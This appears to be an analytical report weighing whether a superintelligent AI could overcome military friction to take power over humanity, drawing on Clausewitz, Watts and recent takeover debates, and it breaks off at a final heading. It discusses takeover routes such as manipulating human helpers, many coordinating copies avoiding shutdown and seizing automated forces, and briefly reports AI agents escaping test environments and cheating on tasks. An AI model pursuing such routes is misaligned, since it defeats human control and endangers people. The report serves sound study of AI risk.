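# Could a superintelligent adversary escape friction and the fog of war?

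## Friction, fog and what escaping them would mean

Wars seldom go as planned. Orders arrive late, vehicles break down, the weather turns bad, and commanders act on wrong reports. Military writers call these problems friction. The fog of war is the part of friction caused by missing, late, false or ambiguous information. Soldiers and scholars have long argued over whether better technology could free an army from either. A newer version of the argument concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and science. If such a system sought power over humanity, friction might wreck its plans, as it has wrecked many human plans, or might barely slow it down.

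In this report, optimists think friction would keep a superintelligence from reliably overpowering humanity. Pessimists think a superintelligence would suffer too little friction, relative to humans, for friction to protect them. Military writing often uses "optimist" in the opposite sense: the "optimists" whom Hughes (2020) sets out to rebut in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* expect AI to clear the fog from the battlefield. The definition of superintelligence used here is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which Compagnoni (2023) adopts in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* It covers only thinking and leaves open what machines, money or people the system commands, though much depends on those resources.

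### Clausewitz on real war and war on paper

The idea of friction comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer of the Napoleonic wars. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) traces his earliest known use of the word to a letter of September 1806, in which he complained that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Less than three weeks later, the French beat that army at Jena and Auerstädt. Over the next two decades, Clausewitz broadened the word's meaning from quarrels at headquarters to almost everything that makes a campaign fall short of its plan.

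The best-known account of friction is in Book I, chapter 7 of Clausewitz's *On War*: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Clausewitz asks the reader to imagine a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, an easy four or five leagues with post-horses on the high road. But at the last station but one there are no horses, or very bad ones. Then come hills, bad roads and a dark night, and the traveller is glad to reach the next station at all and find miserable lodging there. Each obstacle is ordinary, but there are many of them, and each leaves less daylight for dealing with the next.

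For Clausewitz, friction is the one idea that roughly captures what separates real war from war on paper. He compares action in war to walking in water, where the most natural movement becomes hard. Friction multiplies in an army because an army consists of individuals, each with a friction of his own. Discipline is supposed to make a battalion act as one under a commander who answers for the execution of orders, but even the least important man can cause a delay or throw the whole battalion into disorder. Danger and physical exertion make this much worse. Chance can also interfere anywhere, because friction in an army isn't confined to a few known points as it is in a machine. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, or rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

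In Chapter 8, Clausewitz names danger, physical effort, information and friction as the elements that make it hard to act in war, and he groups all four under "general friction". As one item on that list, "friction" means only the resistance within one's own forces. Fog is therefore part of general friction, and an adversary could see through much of the fog and still face plenty of friction. Clausewitz thinks only an army's habituation to war can reduce general friction, and he considers peacetime exercises a weak substitute.

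### Watts's three sources and relative friction

Clausewitz's elements are of very different kinds, and it is hard to tell from his list which of them a machine would share. Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer and defence analyst, identified eight sources of friction in *On War*, including the enemy's independent will and the mismatch between a war's ends and its means. He then reduced them to three he considered basic.

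One source of friction is the physical and cognitive limits of human beings. People can take in, understand and act on only so much information in a given time, and fear, fatigue and responsibility reduce that amount further. Watts attributes these limits to evolution and sees no reliable way around them short of re-engineering the species.

Another is that information is scattered across space and time. The information a commander needs is spread across the terrain, the enemy's headquarters, the commander's own units and the minds of individual people, and some of it is always out of reach at the moment of decision. For example, a commander can't discover an enemy's plan before the enemy has decided on one. Commanders can also lack information about their own side. Watts recounts that when the Israelis began flying remotely piloted aircraft to find enemy targets, the main benefit turned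 out to be learning where their own forces were.

The last is the nonlinearity of combat, meaning that effects are out of proportion to their causes. Each side keeps reacting to the other, and this feedback can magnify a difference too small for anyone to notice into a different outcome, which mathematicians call chaos. The same feedback can also leave a large effort with no effect.

Watts's most important claim is that outcomes depend on relative friction, the difference between the friction one side suffers and the friction its opponent suffers, much more than on the absolute level. His main case is the Gulf War of 1991, which he had studied for the US Air Force's official survey of the air campaign. The American-led coalition suffered plenty of friction. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. By the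 fourth day of the ground offensive, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, did not know where his leading forces were. The coalition still won overwhelmingly, which Watts attributes in large part to the Iraqis having suffered far more friction. In 43 days, coalition crews flew over 68,000 armed sorties and the Iraqis fewer than 1,000. Some of that gap was due to the coalition's size, and Watts grants that Iraq's air force had not been designed to fight such an opponent.

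This makes relative friction a persuasive idea but one that is hard to measure. Watts admits that no one has a common scale for it, since danger, bad luck and misread intelligence share no unit. He proposes two rough indicators, the time each side takes to make a decision and the range of workable options it has left, but does not claim that they cover everything. This limits the argument about AI, because there are reasons to think a superintelligence would suffer less friction than its opponents, but nobody can yet say how much less.

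Watts's argument is also difficult to apply to AI because part of it rests on humans being "in the loop", that is, taking part in the decisions and actions of war. Their presence alone, he writes, seems enough to make friction impossible to eliminate. This is a strong argument about armies made of people, but it does not apply to an adversary that has no people in it. If only one side sheds its human limits, the other is left with relatively more friction. Scattered information and nonlinearity may still cause friction for such an adversary, because neither depends wholly on who is fighting.

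### The quarrel over lifting the fog

Watts was arguing against contemporaries, chiefly Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s. Owens believed that sensors, communications and precision weapons were merging into a single "system-of-systems" that would let American forces know more about a battle than their enemy and act faster on what they knew. As first conceived, it would find and track most or all militarily relevant objects in a cube of space about 200 nautical miles on a side.

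*The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996) argued that the system would reduce fog and friction, and that the side that could reduce them significantly relative to its opponent would win. It did not promise omniscience or omnipotence, and it accepted that weapons would still fail and people would still make mistakes. Owens and Watts therefore agreed about relative friction. Critics have since overstated Owens's claim. A later article in War on the Rocks, for example, says the vice-chairman argued that the new capabilities would banish friction and the fog of war.

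Watts and Owens disagreed about how far technology could reduce fog and friction. Watts accepted that better equipment shifts the balance, and he described as breathtaking the view of the ground that radar aircraft gave commanders in the Gulf. But he expected that reducing friction in one place would make it grow in another, through overload, haste or new openings for deception. Owens grew bolder, writing in *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000) that the new technology challenged all the "hoary dictums" about fog and friction. Watts replied that the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia had shown no sign of this, and that the troubles of the American occupation of Iraq after May 2003 were friction too. McMaster, a serving US Army officer, likewise judged in his study *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) that the assumption that information technology would lift the fog was unfounded.

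In *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a review of Owens's book, Schrage (2001) made the subtler objection that many of the worst conflicts inside the American command during the Gulf and Kosovo wars came from people interpreting excellent data differently. Financial traders likewise see nearly the same information, yet some buy while others sell. Schrage also cited an incident in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. A radar aircraft was watching the area with the kind of equipment Owens wanted more of. But its crew had seldom trained as a team, an identification device on the helicopters apparently failed, and an experienced pilot misidentified them. These were ordinary lapses, like the bad horses and the dark road in Clausewitz's story.

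The same debate has started again, this time about AI instead of sensors. Hughes expects the fog to stay and thinks AI may thicken it. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, Gardner (2024) finds that new technologies reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and may introduce new ones, and expects friction to last as long as humans are involved in war. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, written after this year's war on Iran, Arquilla (2026) counts AI-aided air power as another failure of strategic bombing. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI alone will run the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose.

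The sceptics have the better record so far, but that record concerns technology used by human commanders, who quarrel, tire and misread one another whatever equipment they have. It is weaker evidence about a conflict in which the AI itself is the opponent.

### Four questions that need separating

Compagnoni does consider an AI that acts for itself, and doubts that its conflict with humans would count as war at all, since people do not wage war on apes or cats. The name matters little here. Anything that acts in the world against resistance can meet with friction, whether or not a theorist would call the contest a war. What does cause confusion is that "escaping friction" can mean at least four things:

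1. A superintelligence would face no friction.
2. It would face less friction than its human opponents.
3. It would face little enough friction to win.
4. It would face little enough to win from a weak and watched starting position.

Arguments on both sides shift from one of these to another. Compagnoni, citing Watts, grants that perfect knowledge is impossible because no picture of the world fully matches it, but states in the next sentence that a general AI would "suffer no friction compared to humans". This moves from whether friction can be eliminated to how much less of it an AI would have than humans, without establishing the size of that difference. Optimists make the opposite shift when they show that some friction must remain and conclude that humanity is safe.

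The claim that a superintelligence could eliminate friction is the easiest to dismiss. Watts remarks that believing in zero friction would require overthrowing nonlinear dynamics, the second law of thermodynamics, evolutionary biology and the theorems on the limits of mathematical logic. Only evolutionary biology is specific to living creatures, so the other objections would apply to a machine too. Pessimists can concede this because their argument requires only that the adversary have less friction than its opponents. Watts also calls the hope of driving one's own friction to near zero a false issue that distracts from this relative advantage.

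The claim that a superintelligence would have less friction than humans is much more plausible than the claim that it would have none, but less friction would not guarantee victory. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had less friction than Iraq, far more force, and about five months to plan the first two days of bombing, yet it missed two of its stated aims. Part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, escaped, and much of Iraq's nuclear programme survived the bombing because the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites. A superpower could withstand these failures, and inspectors later dealt with the nuclear programme. A plan to take power over humanity might not survive similar failures, and it would have to end in lasting control, which the Americans in Iraq found harder to achieve than winning battles. Pessimists can also cite Watts, who holds that even a comparatively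 small advantage in friction can have huge consequences once feedback magnifies it.

Whether an AI would win may depend as much on its starting position as on friction. The coalition had governments, bases and supplies behind it, so it could lose a night's bombing and try again the next day. An AI that had just turned against its developers might run on hardware that other people own and can switch off, and it would have to gather the means to act while those people were watching for signs of this. A mishap that delays an army by a day could expose the AI's whole attempt. How weak and how closely watched the AI would be depends on what people have already handed over to it and how well they monitor it. Its chances of winning could therefore change from one year to the next, even if its friction stayed the same.

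## The case that friction binds any mind

The writers who expect friction to protect humanity did not build their case together, and none of them sets it out in full. Combined, their arguments come to five premises:

1. Taking power over humanity means changing things in the world, and even a perfect plan does not do that by itself.
2. An AI with no body and no recognised authority has to act through people, organisations and machines that it does not fully control.
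3. Those people and organisations make mistakes, lie and follow their own interests, and no planner can fully predict or prevent this.
4. Opponents prepare defences, avoid being predictable and adapt to new weapons.
5. A takeover takes many steps, and each failure costs time and may alert the people who could stop it.

The modest version of the optimists' case is that, if all five premises are true, a takeover would be harder, slower and more visible than many people fear. The strong version is that no mind, however intelligent, could take over reliably. This requires a sixth premise, that no amount of extra intelligence would make the failures rare enough, or minor enough, for the attempt to be worth the risk.

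### A mastermind who depends on other people

*AI Can't Beat Stupid* (Elkus 2023, The New Atlantis) starts from a scenario that the science writer Stuart Ritchie used to illustrate the danger of AI. An AI without a body persuades, bribes and blackmails people in positions of trust until enough of them obey it to cause a catastrophe. Elkus objects that only humans face friction in such stories. They have trouble getting others to do what they want, but the AI has hardly any, even though it depends on people for every physical act.

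Elkus's counterexample is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and he needed informants to tell him how Ukrainians would respond and who might collaborate. Nobody around him had the power to contradict him. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, in what Elkus calls a "recursive chain of bullshit". A planner so far from events is unlikely to notice the deception until it is too late. An AI that worked through bribed or blackmailed helpers would be misled by their lies and errors in the same way.

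The example proves less than Elkus wants it to. By 2022 Putin had dominated Russian politics for two decades with the help of similar subordinates. Relying on them ruined his plan for Ukraine, but he stayed in power at home. Some of the false reporting also came from fear of him, and an AI might be able to check its helpers' reports against other records. Elkus does not expect those records to be much better, because much of the internet's traffic comes from fake users generating fake clicks, and Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. He adds that people would use deceptive software of their own against a scheming AI.

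He also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health agencies, universities and charities failed to get the public to wear masks despite their enormous capacity to process information. The example fairly illustrates how badly planners predict the reactions of a whole population. But a mask campaign needs almost everyone to cooperate, while the villain in Ritchie's scenario needs only some of its targets to give in. How well human unreliability protects against a plan therefore depends on how many people the plan requires and whether one of them could expose it.

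Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, made a cruder version of the point in the talk *Superintelligence* (2016). He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Groups can fail too. In the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were troubling its farmers, but the emus scattered and the campaign failed. Ceglowski tells this story for laughs, and it is weak evidence. It shows only that a limited effort against a dispersed target can fail despite a huge advantage in intelligence. The Australians might have succeeded if they had cared much more about winning, and the emus never threatened their control of the country.

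### Intelligence and power

Elkus accuses intellectuals of overrating intelligence because they would like it to bring power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more careful reason for separating the two in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, as it is commonly defined, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person ever. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. As Patel writes, "The physicists are not running the world." Anyone who argues that an AI would be far more powerful because it was far more intelligent may have switched from the second definition to the first.

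Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

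This reassurance is odd because it also gives reasons to worry. In the British example, intelligence matters a great deal once many clever people work together, and a reader of Patel's essay replied that thousands of cooperating copies of one AI might have the same advantage. If automated firms outcompeted everyone else, AIs could also hold a great deal of authority, because people would have handed it to them.

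Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In November, Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* put it at 2030 at the latest, and possibly 2027, partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. This is a forecast of when AIs will match the best human experts in every field, and it leaves open how much expertise can achieve without authority. But it weakens one of the May essay's supports, the observation that AI systems were becoming smarter through training on tasks such as coding, which had little to do with power. An AI that matched the best experts in every field would presumably match the best negotiators and political organisers too.

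In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further in separating intelligence from power. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and prefer to ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People owe most of that ability to their tools, and AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who have AI's help, and see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

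Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and experiments could test both predictions. Extra computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think good human teams already forecast with close to the lowest possible error. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah had put no particular pressure on humans to become the best possible forecasters. They answered that biology does not set the limit, because people keep extending their abilities with new tools, including AI.

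That answer works well as long as people can trust their tools. If an AI has turned against its developers, the defenders need other AI systems that have not, and a way to tell which those are. Narayanan and Kapoor are relaxed about this because they think controlling AI does not look particularly hard, even without first giving it the right values. Their view of power depends on that belief more than it first appears to.

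### Brilliance against a prepared opponent

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) asks in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* what a country that had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain from it in war. He expects AGI to make better and faster decisions than people, and thinks the gains would be real but easy to exaggerate.

Weisiger's first reason is that good opponents learn to be unpredictable. When they vary what they do, no strategy beats every possible reply, and even a perfect intelligence loses a significant share of the time. Commanders who outwitted a strong enemy usually took risks they could not assess in advance, as the Germans did in France in 1940. An AGI might find the best gamble available and still lose. Weisiger also expects any newly deployed AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, since current AI combines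 impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning.

The other reasons concern obstacles that are already in place. Modern armies disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate a whole battle might find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but it would still take losses. Weisiger thinks an AGI would have its greatest advantage over people in cyber conflict, but the owners of some critical systems have cut them off from outside networks, and he knows of no reliable way round that. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and a single one that got through could do intolerable damage, so no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power by force. Politics is the last obstacle. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the form of government it wanted. Weisiger doubts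 that any message, however well crafted, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and he expects people who suspected AGI propaganda to resist harder.

These arguments concern states that use AGI against other states, and some apply to a rogue AI better than others. The point about gambles applies to any adversary whose opponents can choose their replies. Nuclear deterrence applies less well, because it threatens a country's people and cities, and a rogue AI may have neither to protect. It would need computers and electricity, but people depend on these too and might hesitate to destroy them. The American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq are relevant only if the AI wanted people to accept a particular government.

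Weisiger also allows that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed might overwhelm local defences, in which case the features of modern war that favour the defender might no longer hold. But he argues that in Ukraine each advance in drones has led to new countermeasures, such as jamming equipment and netting, and that the need to replace destroyed machines would limit an AGI's army as it limits any other. This is plausible for a war between two industrial powers, but it does little to show whether defenders would have time to respond to an adversary that had prepared in secret.

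### From hacking to hard power

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, considers an AI that starts where a rogue system probably would, with access to computers and not much else. He was writing after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked companies. Those incidents make Narayanan and Kapoor look too confident about control. Steckler takes the incidents seriously but doubts that they are the first steps towards an AI that overthrows governments by force. To do that, an AI would have to take over armies' existing weapons, build its own, or get armies not to fight.

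Steckler gives the most detail about existing weapons. The American armed forces have over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Their aircraft, ships, tanks and guns are generally kept under guard, need people to operate them and have no connection to the internet. The military company he once commanded had roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of the drones the military now calls "AI-enabled" have human pilots, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

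An AI could seize these forces only if the military first replaced much of its equipment and handed over control. Steckler expects both changes to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

His account of today's equipment is convincing, but his forecast of slow change is less so. Armies that change slowly in peacetime can change quickly in war, as the contest between drones and jammers that Weisiger describes in Ukraine shows. Offline helicopters also give little protection if an AI deceives or coerces the leaders who command them. Steckler includes this possibility in his list and notes that it would work only if subordinate forces obeyed an order to stand down.

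Building new weapons or a whole industrial base runs into different obstacles. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that predictions of human extinction devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to how the killing would happen. The main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligence kills all humans in 2030. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible. A chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing which moves will do it. Kaveh thinks this confidence does not carry over to the physical world, where hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and people may notice the preparations.

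### Who holds the strong version

Few of these writers defend the strong version, though several sound as if they do. Weisiger comes close when he writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". But an AGI that loses a significant share of its battles may still win most of them, and he concludes only that the first country to have one would gain less than people expect. Kaveh calls extinction scenarios highly unrealistic for the foreseeable future, and the title qualifies "ever" with "probably". Kaveh's claim also concerns extinction, and an AI could take power over people without killing them all.

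Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as the median outcome. They say they do not know what will follow the advanced AI they describe, so they make no claim about every possible mind. Steckler clearly holds the modest version. He accepts that each obstacle could be overcome, but argues that overcoming them all is unlikely and that the attempt would give people time to become more alert to the danger. Patel's argument is mostly about how AIs would gain power, and it fits either version.

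Lindsay, a scholar of international security and one of the harshest sceptics, belongs in neither group. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) argues that machines can observe, predict and strike but cannot supply the judgment that guides a war, including its goals and values. He puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. If he is right, the superintelligent adversary will not exist, so friction is not needed to stop it.

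Elkus moves between the two versions. Near the end, he concedes that none of his objections "decisively refute machine super-apocalypse scenarios", then closes by suggesting that machines may not be able to win the struggle with flawed humanity either. His firmer conclusion is that these scenarios are bad science fiction, because they let human selfishness and unreason help the machine but never hinder it. That is a good reason to distrust a story in which everything goes right for the AI, but it does not establish how often things would go wrong.

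The evidence for the sixth premise is thin for the same reason. Putin, the German generals and the American health agencies all had human minds, so their troubles show that intelligence within the human range leaves plenty of friction, but not how quickly failures would become rarer as intelligence rose beyond that range. Defending the strong version would require a limit that applies to every mind, and the most promising candidate is chaos, which makes exact long-range prediction impossible however clever the forecaster is. The modest version needs no such limit, but the friction it describes would protect people only if they noticed the slower, more visible takeover and acted while they still could.

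## The case that a superintelligence would suffer far less friction than humans

Pessimists can accept nearly all of the optimists' examples, such as Putin's informants lying to him and Schwarzkopf losing track of his own leading troops. But the side that ran into trouble was made up of people, and much of its trouble had human causes. Watts's three sources of friction help show how much friction a non-human adversary would still face.

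### Watts's sources applied to a machine

Pessimists expect a superintelligence's largest advantage to come from its lack of human limits. Fear, fatigue and wounded pride slow an army down, and orders become garbled as they pass from one person to the next. An AI does not tire, and it has no career to protect by sending a superior good news. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, lists endurance and reliability among the advantages that will push armies towards automation. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that opposes building superintelligence, adds speed and memory. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That figure overstates the difference in thinking speed, since each step of an AI's reasoning takes a vast number of switches, but current systems already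 write text and code much faster than people. These advantages remove friction only from the work the AI does itself. Where it still needs human helpers, their lies and mistakes can affect its plans, as Elkus argued.

Scattered information would hamper a superintelligence too, but perhaps less than it hampers humans. A human staff passes reports up through several ranks, and each summary leaves out some detail. Many copies of one AI could read the original reports at once and share what they found, if copies cooperate as smoothly as pessimists expect. However fast they worked, though, they could not discover a decision that the enemy had not yet made.

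An AI could also increase its opponents' uncertainty, which would improve its relative position just as much as reducing its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might help one state against another by exposing submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding. It might also act as a "fog of war machine" that masks a state's intentions behind elaborate deceptions. Weisiger instead forecasts that nuclear weapons will stay easier to hide than to find.

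Nonlinearity is the hardest source of friction for pessimists to dismiss, because tiny unmeasured differences would make a superintelligence's long-range predictions fail too. They reply that nonlinearity limits both sides, and that an adversary can use feedback to adjust to events it could not have predicted. Humans also do this, so the advantage would go to the side that corrects its mistakes faster and better.

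The pessimists' case therefore depends on a superintelligence facing much less friction than its human opponents. An example of an AI blundering doesn't refute that case unless the AI would blunder about as often, and as badly, as they would.

### Foreseeing the winner without the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the chess comparison that Kaveh rejects. They argue that people would lose to an AI that was generally more capable than they are, just as they lose to Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Only someone who played as well as Stockfish could foresee its winning moves.

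The chapter "We'd Lose" makes this case. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, it also answers the common objections that an AI is stuck inside a computer, that it can't break the laws of physics, and that it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

The chess argument is a good reply to people who refuse to worry until someone describes exactly how the AI would win, but it is a weaker reason for confidence that the AI would win. People trust Stockfish to beat them because it and similar programs have beaten so many people, and there is no such record of conflicts between humanity and an AI. Chess also leaves out most of what Clausewitz meant by friction. Both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, and their pieces always move where they send them.

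Stockfish does support the pessimists in another respect, because it dominates even the best human players despite having blind spots, which Weisiger also expects in any new AGI. In the discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, chess players point out that the program misjudges some "fortresses", positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. People can also solve some composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves long because every move is forced, while the computer fails because it has too many branches to search.

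### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Training an AI takes much more computation than running it, so anyone with enough computers to train one can then use them to run a huge number of copies. He adapted figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and imagined an AI, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do remotely.

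Karnofsky assumed that training this AI would take about 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, rent more computers and multiply further.

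The result is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would cut the total from 300 million copies to about 30 million, still more than ten times the size of the American forces. Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central assumptions for both costs would give more than 300 million. A reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have none left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that funding would soon follow once the AI proved valuable, which seems right given how much companies already spend on AI.

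Karnofsky then asks the reader to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, similar in size to our own, on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius. A plan with so many workers could also survive the loss of some of them.

The comparison assumes the copies would work together against people. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), looking back a year after the book came out, cite the swarms of AI agents that coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. Karnofsky's argument is weakest on what happens when people start switching off servers. He admits this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them would find some way to become safe from shutdown. Optimists doubt this step, and a large population doesn't help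 much if its owners can turn it off before then.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used historical examples to dispute the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His examples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled the city two years later.

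Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all suffered a great deal of friction. Cortés disobeyed his superiors by setting out, knew little more than rumours of a rich empire, and had to beat the troops they sent after him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Afonso took the port of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. But their opponents made worse misjudgements. The Incas, for example, did not foresee that Pizarro would kidnap their emperor. This fits Watts's claim about relative friction well.

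Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better, but not overwhelmingly better, technology, as well as greater diplomatic and strategic skill. That skill came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. These conquests can't confirm this, since the conquistadors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered.

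Readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox, measles and other Old World illnesses devastated the peoples of the Americas, who had no immunity to them. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso. Even if it had destroyed 90% of the Aztecs' and Incas' strength, he argued, a force that could conquer a region 10,000 times its size would still have conquered the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size. The critics argued more convincingly that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command and its ability to act together. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories of the period.

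The conquistadors' local allies create another difficulty. They set local factions against one another and fought alongside some of them, so the forces that won were much larger than the ones that landed. Kokotajlo counts this as part of the conquistadors' skill and infers that an AI takeover might look more like a war between groups of humans than a war between humans and robots. One group, with AI advisers, would defeat the others, and the advisers would then turn out to be in charge. That is plausible, but the AI would again depend on people with plans of their own.

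The comparison also has a counterexample in Japan. In the 1850s it faced Western powers whose technological lead may have been just as large, yet it modernised without being conquered. One reader credited this to Japanese leaders being as skilled at diplomacy as the foreigners. Another noted that Inca armies did better in open battle once they were used to horses. Opponents who survive the first shock can learn, so the speed of a takeover matters a great deal.

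### Armies that hand over the means

Khursheed and Turner argue in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026) that an AI might not need to seize an arsenal if armies put it in charge of one. Steckler cites their work as a summary of such scenarios, then explains why he doubts them.

Torges explains how the handover could remove a kind of friction that protects people. In a human army, a general's order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the ranks. Anyone along the way can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. This makes an army clumsier, but it also stops one corrupt or mistaken commander from using the whole force to do something terrible.

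Armies are already replacing some of the people who could hesitate. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones instead of human pilots. If machines also took over the ranks above, a corrupted order could spread through the force "without any friction or obstacle". A hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI would then need to control only the top. The danger grows well before machines replace every human, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

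Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the best-known case of such hesitation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors when a computer falsely reported an American missile launch. Keating warns, though, that keeping a human in the loop doesn't eliminate the pitfalls of AI-enabled weapons.

There is evidence that the handover has started. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine on 6 July 2026, in which AI guided a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. The software was looking for fuel canisters and found some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians running for shelter. The attack shows that an army at war will release weapons it can't call back, and that these weapons still make fatal errors. Software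 that recognises fuel canisters is also far less capable than an AI that could command an army.

It is much less clear how far the handover will go, and how soon. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that competition for speed will eventually push humans out of the loop, but that this will take decades. Torges thinks an army may have little choice but to automate once its enemy has. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is deployed, and recommends that the US Congress require certification before the military awards a contract.

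Torges also describes safeguards, borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons, that could restore some of the lost protection. Armies can authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any one system can reach, and require several people to agree before committing forces. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two because they protect the commanders' own control, but they often resist the third because it restricts them.

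### What the case cannot do without

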